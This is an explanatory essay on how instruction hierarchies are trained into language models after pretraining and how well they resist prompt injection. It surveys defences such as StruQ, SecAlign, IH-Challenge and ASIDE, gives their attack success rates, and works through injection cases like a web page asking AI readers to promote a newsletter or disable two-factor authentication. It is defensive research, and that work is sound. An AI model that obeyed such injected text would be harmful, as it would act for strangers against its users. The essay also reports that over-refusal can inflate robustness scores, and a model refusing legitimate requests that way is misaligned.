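# Instruction hierarchies added after pretraining and their robustness to prompt injection

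## Roles, authority and prompt injection

An instruction hierarchy ranks sources of instructions to determine which one a language model should obey when they conflict. For example, a customer-service assistant receives instructions from the company that built it and requests from customers, and it may also read web pages or emails written by strangers. These sources sometimes disagree. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker uses a low-ranked source to supply text that the model treats as an instruction with more authority than it has. Developers normally teach the ranking after the model has learned most of what it knows about language. One proposed explanation for why prompt injection succeeds is that a ranking added so late is weaker than what the model learned before it. Assessing that explanation requires understanding what a model receives as input and when in training it learns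 to tell one source from another.

### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text such as a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A chat window shows separate messages from separate speakers, but the model does not receive that layout. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the pages a tool has fetched and the model's own earlier answers and reasoning all arrive as one continuous string. This string is the model's only record of the conversation, so if someone deletes an exchange from it, the model continues as if that exchange had never happened.

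Ye and colleagues compare this with how people easily tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech, because the two reach them by different routes. Many conventional programs also have separate routes. For example, a well-written database application passes the command and the customer's name separately, so the database never executes the name. A standard language model has no such separation, and any token can affect how the model processes later tokens, regardless of who wrote it.

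### Role tags

Developers restore some structure to the string with role tags, special tokens that mark a stretch of text as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool text. System text usually holds standing instructions from whoever runs the model or the application. User text comes from the person making requests, and assistant text is the model's reply. Reasoning text is the working that some models produce before they reply, and tool text is what a program returns, such as a search result or the contents of a file. Companies define these roles slightly differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, reserves the system role for OpenAI's own messages and gives application builders a separate developer role.

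A token is "special" because of its place in the model's vocabulary, the numbered list of all the tokens the model can process. Most entries correspond to ordinary strings of characters, but a special token has its own entry, and the software that serves the model inserts it by number. If a user types the characters that represent a tag, the software normally converts them into several ordinary tokens, such as a bracket, a word and another bracket, whose numbers differ from the real tag's. An outsider therefore cannot normally create a special token by typing, although anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls the whole string and can insert any token.

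This protects the tag but doesn't guarantee where the text after it came from. In OpenAI's scheme, the application sets the role of each message, and a developer may submit text under the assistant role that the model never produced. The user role is also a catch-all for data that someone wants to supply. A tag therefore records where the application put a piece of text, which usually indicates where the text came from. Ye and colleagues observe that developers now also rely on tags to indicate how far to trust a passage, whether an adversary might have written it, what persona the model should keep up, and whether the model should be writing rough notes or a finished answer.

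### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Ye and colleagues give the example of a model from the GPT-3 era, around 2020, which might respond to a simple sum with another sum, since lists of sums are common in writing. Users worked around this by typing the names of two speakers into the prompt, so that the most likely continuation was the second speaker's answer. This worked because the pretraining text contained a lot of dialogue. With ChatGPT, in 2022, OpenAI replaced the typed names with tags that software inserts and users cannot alter. Tool and reasoning tags were added later, each to meet an immediate engineering need.

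Post-training is the later training that turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations; preference optimisation, which makes answers that raters prefer more likely; and reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Role tags normally acquire their function at this stage. OpenAI notes in the Spec that a language model can continue any input, and that the company fine-tuned its own models on inputs formatted as conversations.

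A model has to learn both what each tag marks and whose instructions take priority. It could sort every passage correctly by source and still follow whichever instruction was most recent or most insistently worded. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), the OpenAI paper that proposed training models on an explicit ranking, starts from the claim that models often gave developers' instructions and strangers' text the same priority. Before post-training, a base model has already been trained on many commands, quotations and conversations, and has learned some patterns in how people respond to them.

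### A published ranking

OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec sets out six levels, from the highest to the lowest:

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Root | Sections of the Spec that no message can override |
| System | System-level sections of the Spec; system messages, which only OpenAI can supply |
| Developer | Developer-level sections of the Spec; messages from the builder of the application |
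| User | User-level sections of the Spec; messages from the end user |
| Guideline | Sections of the Spec that even an implicit cue can override |
| No authority | Assistant and tool messages; quoted or untrusted text, images and files inside any message |

To apply the ranking, the model should first collect the candidate instructions from the Spec itself and from the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. Each candidate takes the level of the section or message that contains it. The model should then discard any candidate that conflicts with the letter or implied intent of a higher one, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake, and follow the rest. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set the model up as a mathematics tutor that gives hints and withholds solutions. When a student demands the full solution, the model should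 give another hint. If two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

Much of the Spec is less rigid than this suggests, because most of its provisions are defaults. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. The level that matters for prompt injection is the bottom one, where text has no authority unless someone at a higher level grants it. Under the Spec, the model should recognize when this has happened.

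OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The chain of command is now in the section on faithfulness to human intent (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. But OpenAI lowered the principle on controlling side effects from root to user level. It also made manipulation by third parties a separate risk category, where the 2025 text had treated malicious instructions on websites as one cause of "misaligned goals".

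According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the revision also adds a rule that preferences the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. This rule now applies in more cases because OpenAI puts greater weight on inference. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values. A model that uses more context to infer what people want can pick up misleading cues from more places.

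The Spec is a statement of intended behaviour, so it is poor evidence of how any particular model behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as an interface and not an implementation, and says it leaves out token formats and training recipes because these may change. The article also gives several reasons why OpenAI's models fall short of the Spec. Training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach something contrary to it, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, in which case it would look obedient on any test that resembled its training but could behave differently when the situation changed.

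### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's or OpenAI's instructions. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer has authorised a car dealer's chatbot to offer deals from a catalogue. A customer tries to make the chatbot abandon those instructions and sell a car for a dollar, and it should decline.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves text where the model will come across it while working for someone else, such as in a web page, email or document. The victim is often the user, who has done nothing unusual and may never see the text. Indirect injection matters more as models come to work as agents, which operate tools and take actions over many steps, because agents read a lot of material from strangers and can also send messages or change files.

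Neither kind requires the attacker to forge a role tag. In the indirect case, the software puts the text behind a genuine tool tag, and the attack succeeds if the model still acts on it as if the user had asked. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the fact that models tend to infer a passage's role from its style as well as its tag.

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If an attack works in 30 of 200 attempts, the rate is 15 per cent. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 2 per cent and fifty tries, that chance is about 64 per cent. Real attempts are seldom independent, but a low rate per attempt can still be compatible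 with a high chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. The rate also depends on the choice of attacks, so a rate measured on one collection may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

### A page with a request in it

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about composting. In one sentence on the page, the owner asks AI systems to end by recommending the site's newsletter. When the agent writes its summary, its context contains the developer's message, the user's request, perhaps some reasoning, the agent's call to its browser and, after a tool tag, the entire page. The newsletter sentence may be twenty tokens among several thousand.

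Under the chain of command, the agent should start with the instructions that have authority, say the developer's request for short summaries and the user's request for a summary of this page. The sentence about the newsletter is in a tool message, so it has no authority by default. It could gain authority only if somebody higher up delegated it, and a request to summarise a page is not a request to follow the page's instructions. The agent should therefore treat the sentence as information, describing the advice on composting and leaving out the recommendation. It could mention that the page contains a request to AI readers, since reporting a request is different from carrying it out. OpenAI includes a very similar case in the Spec, in which a page contains an instruction for language models to add a link to their responses, and the response that complies with the Spec omits the link. The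 company points out that such a link might lead to a malicious site, and that a more elaborate instruction might cause the model to leak information about the user.

If the user had asked the agent to set up reminders from the schedule on the page, the schedule would carry the user's authority. The line about the newsletter still would not, because nothing suggests that the user meant to include it. If the user had pasted the page into the request without quotation marks, that line would be tagged as user text, but OpenAI wants the model to make its best guess at where the pasted text begins and still treat it as quoted. Conversely, a user who asks a programming agent for a new feature generally does expect it to follow the instructions in the project's own documentation, even though these arrive as tool text.

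For such cases OpenAI asks the model to use judgement. It should ignore tool instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should act on its best guess and state the assumption prominently. In one example from the Spec, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page, but an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The model should check with the user before going ahead, even though the user did delegate authority to that page.

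A model could therefore read every role tag correctly and still fall for some injections because it misjudged what the user meant to delegate. We would learn little from such failures about whether the ranking itself is weak. The composting page is a cleaner test because the tag and the user's evident intention imply the same response.

### Jailbreaking

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get a model to produce something that its safety rules forbid. The attempt usually comes from the user, who has the authority to instruct the model but not to override those rules. A jailbreak is objectionable because of its content, whereas a prompt injection is objectionable because of its source and may ask for something harmless. For example, recommending a composting newsletter would be fine if the user had asked for it.

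Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap in practice. A web page may carry an injected request for forbidden material, and a user may try to get such material by passing off a message as an instruction from the developer. *The Instruction Hierarchy* groups both among the attacks that let adversaries overwrite a model's original instructions. Many of the Model Spec's safety rules have root authority, so a successful jailbreak against one of them is also a case of lower-ranked text prevailing over higher-ranked text. But plenty of jailbreaks make no claim to authority. They disguise the request or argue for it, and a model may comply because it fails to recognise the content as harmful, even when it has correctly identified who is asking. A success rate on a set of jailbreaks therefore mixes failures of ranking with failures to recognise harm, while a test with harmless injected requests, like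 the one on the composting page, excludes failures to recognise harm.

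## How a hierarchy is added to a pretrained model

Most published methods teach a pretrained model a hierarchy by fine-tuning it on examples in which two sources disagree and the target response follows the higher-ranked one. Some researchers also change the model's internals so that every token carries a label showing which source it came from.

### Aligned and misaligned instructions

The training recipe in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024) divides lower-ranked instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. An aligned instruction fits the aims of the higher-ranked instructions, and the model should follow it. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish. A misaligned instruction opposes those aims or is unrelated to them, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed. Training needs both kinds because a model that saw only misaligned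 examples could learn to ignore everything a user asks.

To make aligned examples, the OpenAI researchers had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to give the answer the whole request would have received. For misaligned examples, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

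For fixed tasks such as summarising or translating, the researchers trained the model to treat any instructions in the text as data, since a developer who asks for a summary wants one whatever the text contains. They generated target answers with an extra system message stating this rule, and discarded every case where GPT-4 found that the injection had still worked. They then trained the model on the remaining answers without the message, which moved the rule from the prompt into the model's weights. For web browsing, they trained a second model to place misleading instructions in search results and used the answers from before the injection as targets. They assumed that every instruction on a web page was misaligned. The later Model Spec is less crude and lets a user delegate authority to a page.

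The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's ratings. They compared it with a model that had the same training in general capabilities but no hierarchy examples. The largest gain in robustness was 63 per cent, in resistance to requests for the system message. Describing the ranking in the system message, with no additional training, worked far less well.

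They had also deliberately left some attacks out of the training data, including jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords and injections through tools other than the browser. Robustness to these improved by up to 34 per cent, and *The Instruction Hierarchy* concludes that the model had internalised the ranking. The improvement shows that the model had learned more than a list of known attacks, but a model that had only started treating more inputs as attacks would also do better on all of these tests. There were some signs of this. The trained model followed harmless instructions nearly as often as the comparison model on most tests, but did worse on innocent questions about its system message and on harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

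### StruQ and reserved tokens

Two months earlier, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a simpler, two-level ranking in which the model follows the application's instruction and treats everything else as data.

StruQ combines ordinary software with a fine-tuned model. The software receives the instruction and the data separately and joins them with reserved tokens that mark where each begins. Before joining them, it deletes anything in the data that matches these tokens, repeating until no matches remain, so an outsider cannot forge the boundary.

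Reserved tokens are new to the model, so they have no embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model) from pretraining. Chen and colleagues copied a starting embedding for each reserved token from an ordinary token with a related meaning, such as the word "instruction", and adjusted it during fine-tuning. This greatly improved the answers, because instruction tuning alone was not enough for the model to learn a new embedding from scratch.

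For training data they used Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, accompanying data and responses. They left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, wherever an example had a data field, they added an instruction taken from elsewhere in the collection and kept the response to the original instruction as the target. Fine-tuning then minimised the standard loss

L = −log p(y⁺ | x),

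where x is the input with its injected instruction, y⁺ is the response to the legitimate instruction, and p(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the model gives to that response.

Chen and colleagues applied this defence to two base models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and attacked each on 208 examples. Without the defence, the most effective hand-written attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time against either model. With it, no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time. The quality of the models' answers barely changed. GPT-4 preferred Llama's answers to a reference model's 67.2 per cent of the time before and 67.6 per cent after, while Mistral's figure fell from 80.0 to 78.7 per cent. Attacks optimised by a program for each example were harder to stop, and the strongest still succeeded 58 per cent of the time against Llama, down from 97 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time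 against Mistral. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to resist injections unrelated to the task, but did not fully generalise to ones that the program had fitted to it.

### SecAlign and preference optimisation

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri et al., 2024) attributes StruQ's weakness to its loss function. The loss trains the model to make the right response more likely, but does nothing specific to discourage the attacker's preferred response among the enormous number of others the model could produce. SecAlign therefore trains the model on pairs of responses, one to encourage and one to discourage.

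The pairs require no human labour. The researchers take an example from a public instruction dataset and add the instruction from a second example to its data. The desired response is the first example's answer, and the undesired response is the second example's answer. Because the data is so uniform, a model can learn shortcuts, which are cues that give the right answer in training but are not what the model was meant to learn. Later work found that Meta-SecAlign, the successor to this method, had learned a shortcut based on position.

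Training uses direct preference optimisation, a form of preference optimisation that needs no separate reward model. The loss for one example is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

Here x is again the injected input, y⁺ the desired response and y⁻ the undesired one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given change from π₀ to π counts. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1.

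At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is one half and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training raises the first log ratio by 10 and lowers the second by 20. The difference is 30, which β scales to 3, and the loss falls to about 0.05. The loss depends only on this difference, so training can reduce it by making the undesired response less likely without changing the probability of the desired one. This is roughly what happened on Llama-7B, where the average log probability of the undesired response was about −140 after StruQ and about −300 after SecAlign, while that of the desired response changed little.

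Optimised attacks succeeded 89 per cent of the time against Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97 per cent against Llama3-8B-Instruct. StruQ reduced these rates to 27 and 45 per cent, and SecAlign to 1 and 8 per cent, without making ordinary answers worse. The training adjusted fewer than 0.5 per cent of the weights, so a small change late in training can have a large effect on behaviour, at least against the attacks in these tests.

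### IH-Challenge and reinforcement learning

StruQ and SecAlign concern a single boundary between instruction and data. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, returned to OpenAI's longer ranking of system, developer, user and tool. They defined the right behaviour by elimination. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the top. Then

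Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

For example, if the system message requires valid JSON and the user asks for French, the model should write French inside valid JSON. If the user asks for plain prose instead, no response can satisfy both, so the model should follow the system message.

This rule is more permissive than the Model Spec toward the lowest-ranked sources. On the composting page, a summary that ends by recommending the newsletter could satisfy the developer, the user and the page's owner together. Read literally, the rule would require the agent to include the recommendation, whereas under the Spec the owner's sentence has no authority. The rule settles conflicts between sources but doesn't define which sources are entitled to give instructions.

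#### Building the tasks

OpenAI's project summary, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists three ways in which simple reinforcement learning on conflicting instructions can go wrong. The model may understand the ranking of instructions but fail because the task is too complicated. If a second language model assigns the rewards, it may make mistakes. The model being trained may also find a shortcut, typically refusing everything that looks risky.

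IH-Challenge addresses these with easy tasks that a short Python program can grade. A task might require the response to contain a certain word, be valid JSON or keep a PIN secret. Some tasks combine two to six such constraints, and others ask the model to extract an item from a message and report it in a strict format. Another group of tasks guards against over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a request for a password that the higher-ranked message has said is not confidential. Refusing these requests counts as a failure.

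A language model drafted a skeleton for each task, with a high-ranked instruction, a grading program and a gap for the lower-ranked message. Guo and colleagues kept only the skeletons whose graders correctly sorted sample responses into passes and failures, and then reviewed them by hand. During training, an attacking model without safety guardrails filled the gap. It tried candidate messages on the current version of the model in training, received the grader's scores for the responses and revised its message within a fixed budget. The model in training then produced several responses to the final message, and the learning algorithm made the ones that passed more likely. The attacking model's weights never changed, but its attacks became harder as the model in training improved. To protect general abilities, the researchers mixed in some tasks on skills such as writing and tool use.

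#### GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5-Mini-R

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Some of the individual scores follow, where higher is better.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| System against user, internal conversations | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user, internal conversations | 0.83 | 0.95 |
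| System against developer, internal conversations | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| TensorTrust, system against user | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| System IFEval | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| CyberSecEval 2, prompt injection | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection set | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Over-refusal, IH-Challenge tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
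| Over-refusal, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Many of these tests differ a good deal from the training tasks, and some need a language model to grade them, so the gains reflect more than practice on the training tasks. The training also made the model more responsive to written safety policies. With such a policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, with no loss of helpfulness. In a separate test where people could keep revising their attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 36.2 to 11.7 per cent.

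The largest gain, from 0.44 to 1.00, is on a fixed set of attacks. The model can now handle all of them, so this test can't measure any remaining weakness. The score on CyberSecEval 2 improved by only three points, and the handling of conflicts between system and developer messages didn't improve. Two of the six scores for general abilities, the chat win rate and the preference score, fell by five and six points. OpenAI heads the table of these scores "No capability regressions", but the research paper more accurately calls the drops slight regressions.

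The researchers also trained a version without the tasks that penalise over-refusal. It scored slightly higher on robustness than the version trained on the full mixture (0.957 against 0.941), but lower on avoiding over-refusal (0.831 against 0.950) and on helpfulness (0.613 against 0.773). A model can therefore score higher on robustness by refusing too much.

#### Additional safeguards

Companies often use other safeguards around a model, and Guo and colleagues tested five. One repeated the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked text, and another stated the ranking in the system message. The other three used a second copy of the same model to judge the response, rewrite it, or choose the best of four responses.

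Most of these measures helped GPT-5-Mini. For instance, repeating the instruction and rewriting the response improved robustness but slightly reduced general ability. For GPT-5-Mini-R, the same measures brought small gains in robustness and larger losses in general ability, and some made both scores worse. Plausibly, the reminders gave the original model something that the trained model had already learned. However, the comparison used static attacks, a fixed set written without regard to the defence. Against adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defence, the judge of responses still reduced the success rate.

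### SecOPD and feedback on single tokens

IH-Challenge passes or fails a whole response, which is an imprecise signal when a model answers the user's question correctly and then adds the sentence an attacker asked for. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, August 2026) scores each token separately.

During training, the model responds to an input that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same response alongside a clean version of the input and computes how likely each token would have been. The feedback on token z is

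A = log π₀(z | clean input) − log π(z | injected input),

where both probabilities also take account of the response up to that point. If the injection gives a token a probability of 0.5, and its probability on the clean input would have been 0.001, then A is about −6.2 and training discourages the token. Tokens that answer the user's question have similar probabilities in both cases and receive little correction. The aim is the one that *The Instruction Hierarchy* set for misaligned instructions, to respond as though they were absent, but the signal here is much finer.

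On the open model Qwen3.6-27B, static attacks on a text benchmark succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time after training with SecOPD and 28.9 per cent after Meta-SecAlign. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded 9.0 and 94.0 per cent of the time, respectively. The two methods were closer on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, where attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time after SecOPD and 5.5 per cent after Meta-SecAlign. Reinforcement learning with one score per response lowered the AgentDojo rate to 0.7 per cent, but that model completed fewer ordinary tasks, 82.5 per cent compared with 90.7.

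### Source labels in the embeddings

All the methods so far mark the source of a passage with a few tokens at its edges. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that this signal may fade over a long document. Their method, ISE, adds a learned vector to every token according to its source. If token m is the word xₘ and comes from source hₘ, the model receives

eₘ = E_tok[xₘ] + E_seg[hₘ],

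where E_tok is the ordinary table of token embeddings and E_seg is a new table with one row each for system, user, data and output. The application supplies hₘ, so nothing in the text can alter it. The addition is tiny. Llama-3-8B's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so four rows amount to 16,384 new parameters in a model of eight billion.

Wu and colleagues trained the new table together with the rest of the model during supervised fine-tuning. After training on ordinary instruction data without attacks, Llama-2-13B resisted 50.6 per cent of injections on average with reserved tokens and 66.4 per cent with ISE. Against the most effective attack, it resisted 7.2 and 40.4 per cent respectively. ISE's advantage was smaller when the training data included attacks. Both versions then resisted more than 99 per cent of attacks similar to those in training. On attacks of a different form, the model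 resisted 90.3 per cent with ISE and 82.9 per cent with reserved tokens.

#### A rotation in place of an added vector

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed transformation with nothing to learn. A token in an instruction keeps its usual embedding e. The same token in data receives Re, where R divides the dimensions into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

R(a, b) = (−b, a).

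The pair (3, 1), for example, becomes (−1, 3). Multiplying the two pairs term by term and adding gives −3 + 3 = 0, so they are perpendicular. The same holds for every pair, so each word's instruction form is perpendicular to its data form. The rotation also preserves lengths and angles, so the relations between words that the model learned in pretraining still hold within the data.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary instruction data that contained no attacks. To measure how well the models separated instructions from data, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction or the data and checked whether the model carried it out only when it was in the instruction. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over models with standard embeddings. On two indirect injection tests, average attack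 success rates fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent and from 15.3 to 8.8 per cent.

Results varied widely between models. On a third test, based on the StruQ attacks, the rate fell from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on average, but two models accounted for most of the drop. Mistral 7B's rate fell from 33.4 to 9.6 per cent, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 43.3 to 41.3. There is better evidence that the rotation itself matters. When the researchers gave injected words their instruction form in a trained ASIDE model and changed nothing else, the model carried out the injection almost twice as often.

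In the same experiments, ISE brought no consistent improvement over standard embeddings, which conflicts with the results of Wu and colleagues. The comparison models may explain part of the difference, since those of Zverev and colleagues had both special tokens and a prompt identifying which parts were data. Zverev and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are classifiers that test what information a model's internal activations carry. In the first layer, a probe could tell instructions from data perfectly under either method. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about the level of a standard model under ISE but stayed higher under ASIDE. The effect of an added vector may fade as the model processes the text.

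#### Limiting what the model can attend to

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, September 2026) addresses this fading by also placing the source label inside the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each position in the text draws on every earlier position. Its design, the Provenance-Aware Transformer, adds a learned number to each attention score. This number depends only on the sources of the two tokens, and it starts out strongly negative when a user or assistant token attends to untrusted text. A value of −10, for instance, would divide the untrusted token's weight by about 22,000 before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

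The researchers fitted this to released chat models in two stages. They fine-tuned on 105,000 general examples to accustom the model to the new components, then on about 60,000 examples, about 24,000 of which contained injections. On three benchmarks unlike the training data, attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded at most 0.03 per cent of the time. When the same chat model received the second-stage fine-tuning without the new components, attacks succeeded 0.33 to 8.62 per cent of the time. Switching off the attention adjustment in the finished model raised the rates to between 68 and 90 per cent. The finished model therefore relied on the adjustment, although a model trained without it might have learned to use the embeddings more.

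These rates are less impressive than they look, because in the second-stage data Zhang and colleagues labelled only the injected words as untrusted and gave the surrounding text a trusted label. The labels therefore identified almost exactly which words the model should ignore. A real application usually has only the information that a whole page came from the web, so it would have to label all of it untrusted. The researchers acknowledge that the model then suppresses legitimate content as thoroughly as injected commands. Such an agent would be very unlikely to follow the request on the composting page, but it would also struggle to summarise the page's advice.

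### Why researchers start from pretrained models

Cost is one reason why all of these methods are applied after pretraining. Chen and colleagues note in the StruQ paper that training a leading model from scratch costs millions of dollars, which is impractical for one defence. Another reason is the lack of labelled text. Zverev and colleagues point out that separate embeddings for instructions and data would need a lot of text that records the role of each token, which ordinary web text does not. The designs themselves do not rule out use during pretraining. Wu and colleagues propose using ISE in pretraining as future work, and Zhang and colleagues say their components are compatible with pretraining but they lacked the computing power to try it.

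The methods differ in how late they begin. StruQ, ISE and ASIDE start from base models, which learn to follow instructions and to separate sources at the same time. OpenAI's two projects and the Provenance-Aware Transformer start from models that could already follow instructions. Chen and colleagues tried both starting points with SecAlign and found that models that had already been through commercial instruction tuning became more resistant to optimised attacks. They suspect that the richer data behind the commercial models made the difference. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of timing, so it does not settle whether an earlier start is better. None of these studies taught the same ranking to otherwise identical models at different points in training, so their results cannot show how much of the remaining vulnerability is due to timing.

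## The claim that late-added control is weaker

The claim is that a model follows a ranking of instruction sources less firmly if it learned the ranking in post-training rather than pretraining, and that prompt injection succeeds partly for this reason. A direct test would compare two models that learned the same ranking from the same examples at different points in training. The most natural evidence comes from single models whose earlier habits override the ranking. This evidence can't show that timing is the cause, because those habits might have overridden the ranking even if the model had learned it earlier.

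The word "partly" makes the claim modest. Several causes besides timing could contribute, and the claim would be false only if timing contributed nothing.

### Four meanings of "weaker"

A ranking could be weaker in the sense that the model obeys it less often when nobody is attacking. For example, a developer might restrict an assistant to questions about cooking, and a user who doesn't know this might ask about tax. If the model answers, the ranking has failed without an attack.

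Such failures are easy to confuse with mistakes about where a piece of text came from. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, asked 20 models to edit pasted text that had a casual remark typed below it. With only a line break between the two, the models worked the remark into the edited text in 7.7 to 66.7 per cent of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro turned a user's comment about barely sleeping into part of a technical question. In 19 of the 20 models, this happened more often when the remark suited the pasted text, as a code comment suits code, although these remarks also differed in meaning from the casual ones. The remarks contained no instructions, so these errors were not failures to rank one instruction above another. A test of obedience therefore has to check that the model can tell the sources apart.

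A ranking could also be weaker in the sense that an attacker can override it more easily. A ranking may have this weakness even if it looks strong in ordinary use. StruQ, for example, stopped nearly all hand-written attacks but far fewer optimised ones.

Further training may also erode a late-added ranking more easily. A model might resist every attack at release and then lose some of that resistance when a customer fine-tunes it on mathematics problems. An attack success rate measured before the fine-tuning would not show this loss.

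Finally, the ranking could be less general, so that it holds in conversations like those in the training data but fails with a new tool, language or document format. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a proposal for teaching values through pretraining data, makes a similar claim about alignment as a whole. It reports preliminary results in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model generalised from values it had learned in pretraining, even when post-training left those values out. However, source rankings may behave differently from values.

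### Late in training and late in the context

"Late" can refer to when a model learned something or to where a passage appears in its input. The composting page's request to recommend a newsletter comes after the developer's and the user's messages, perhaps thousands of tokens into the input. A model that favoured recent text might follow that request no matter when it had learned the instruction hierarchy.

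Position also affects how a model represents a passage. Ye and colleagues found that the internal signal marking text as system text weakened steadily with distance from the start of the input, and that inserting system tags later in the input had no effect on it. They suggest this is why system messages lose priority as they get longer. Repeating the developer's instruction after the web page might help, but it would not change the order in which the model learned things. The claim is about lateness in training, so a fair test of it has to keep the position of the text fixed.

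### The argument and its premises

The argument for the claim has four steps:

1. Pretraining teaches a model cues to who is speaking and who has authority.
2. Role tags are absent from pretraining text, or marginal in it.
3. Post-training examples rarely make the tag and the older cues disagree.
4. The model therefore goes on using the older cues, which an attacker can imitate.

Pretraining probably teaches cues to who is speaking, since the typed speaker names that worked on GPT-3 relied on such cues. It is less certain that pretraining teaches which speakers have authority. A model would predict office emails better if it had learned that employees tend to do what managers ask, but it would also have seen employees ignore managers and people grant favours to strangers. It may have learned little more than that a direct request usually gets a response, which would be enough to make injections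 a problem but would not amount to a ranking of speakers by authority.

Role tags are most clearly absent from pretraining when they are reserved tokens such as StruQ's, which had no learned embeddings before fine-tuning. Their absence is less clear for tags in widely used chat formats. Charles Ye (charlescye on the forum LessWrong) presumes that models now see many markers of assistant turns before post-training, because the training data includes transcripts of conversations with AI. If the software turns those markers into ordinary tokens, as it does when a user types them, the model may be learning about a version of the tag that anyone can forge.

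How often tags conflict with older cues depends on the post-training data. Ye and colleagues say that tags and style are perfectly correlated in ordinary conversation data, since text in user tags looks like questions and text in reasoning tags sounds like analysis. But training sets for instruction hierarchies, such as those of StruQ and SecAlign, deliberately include conflicts. The argument applies to models trained on such sets only if the conflicts are too few or too uniform to change which cue the model uses.

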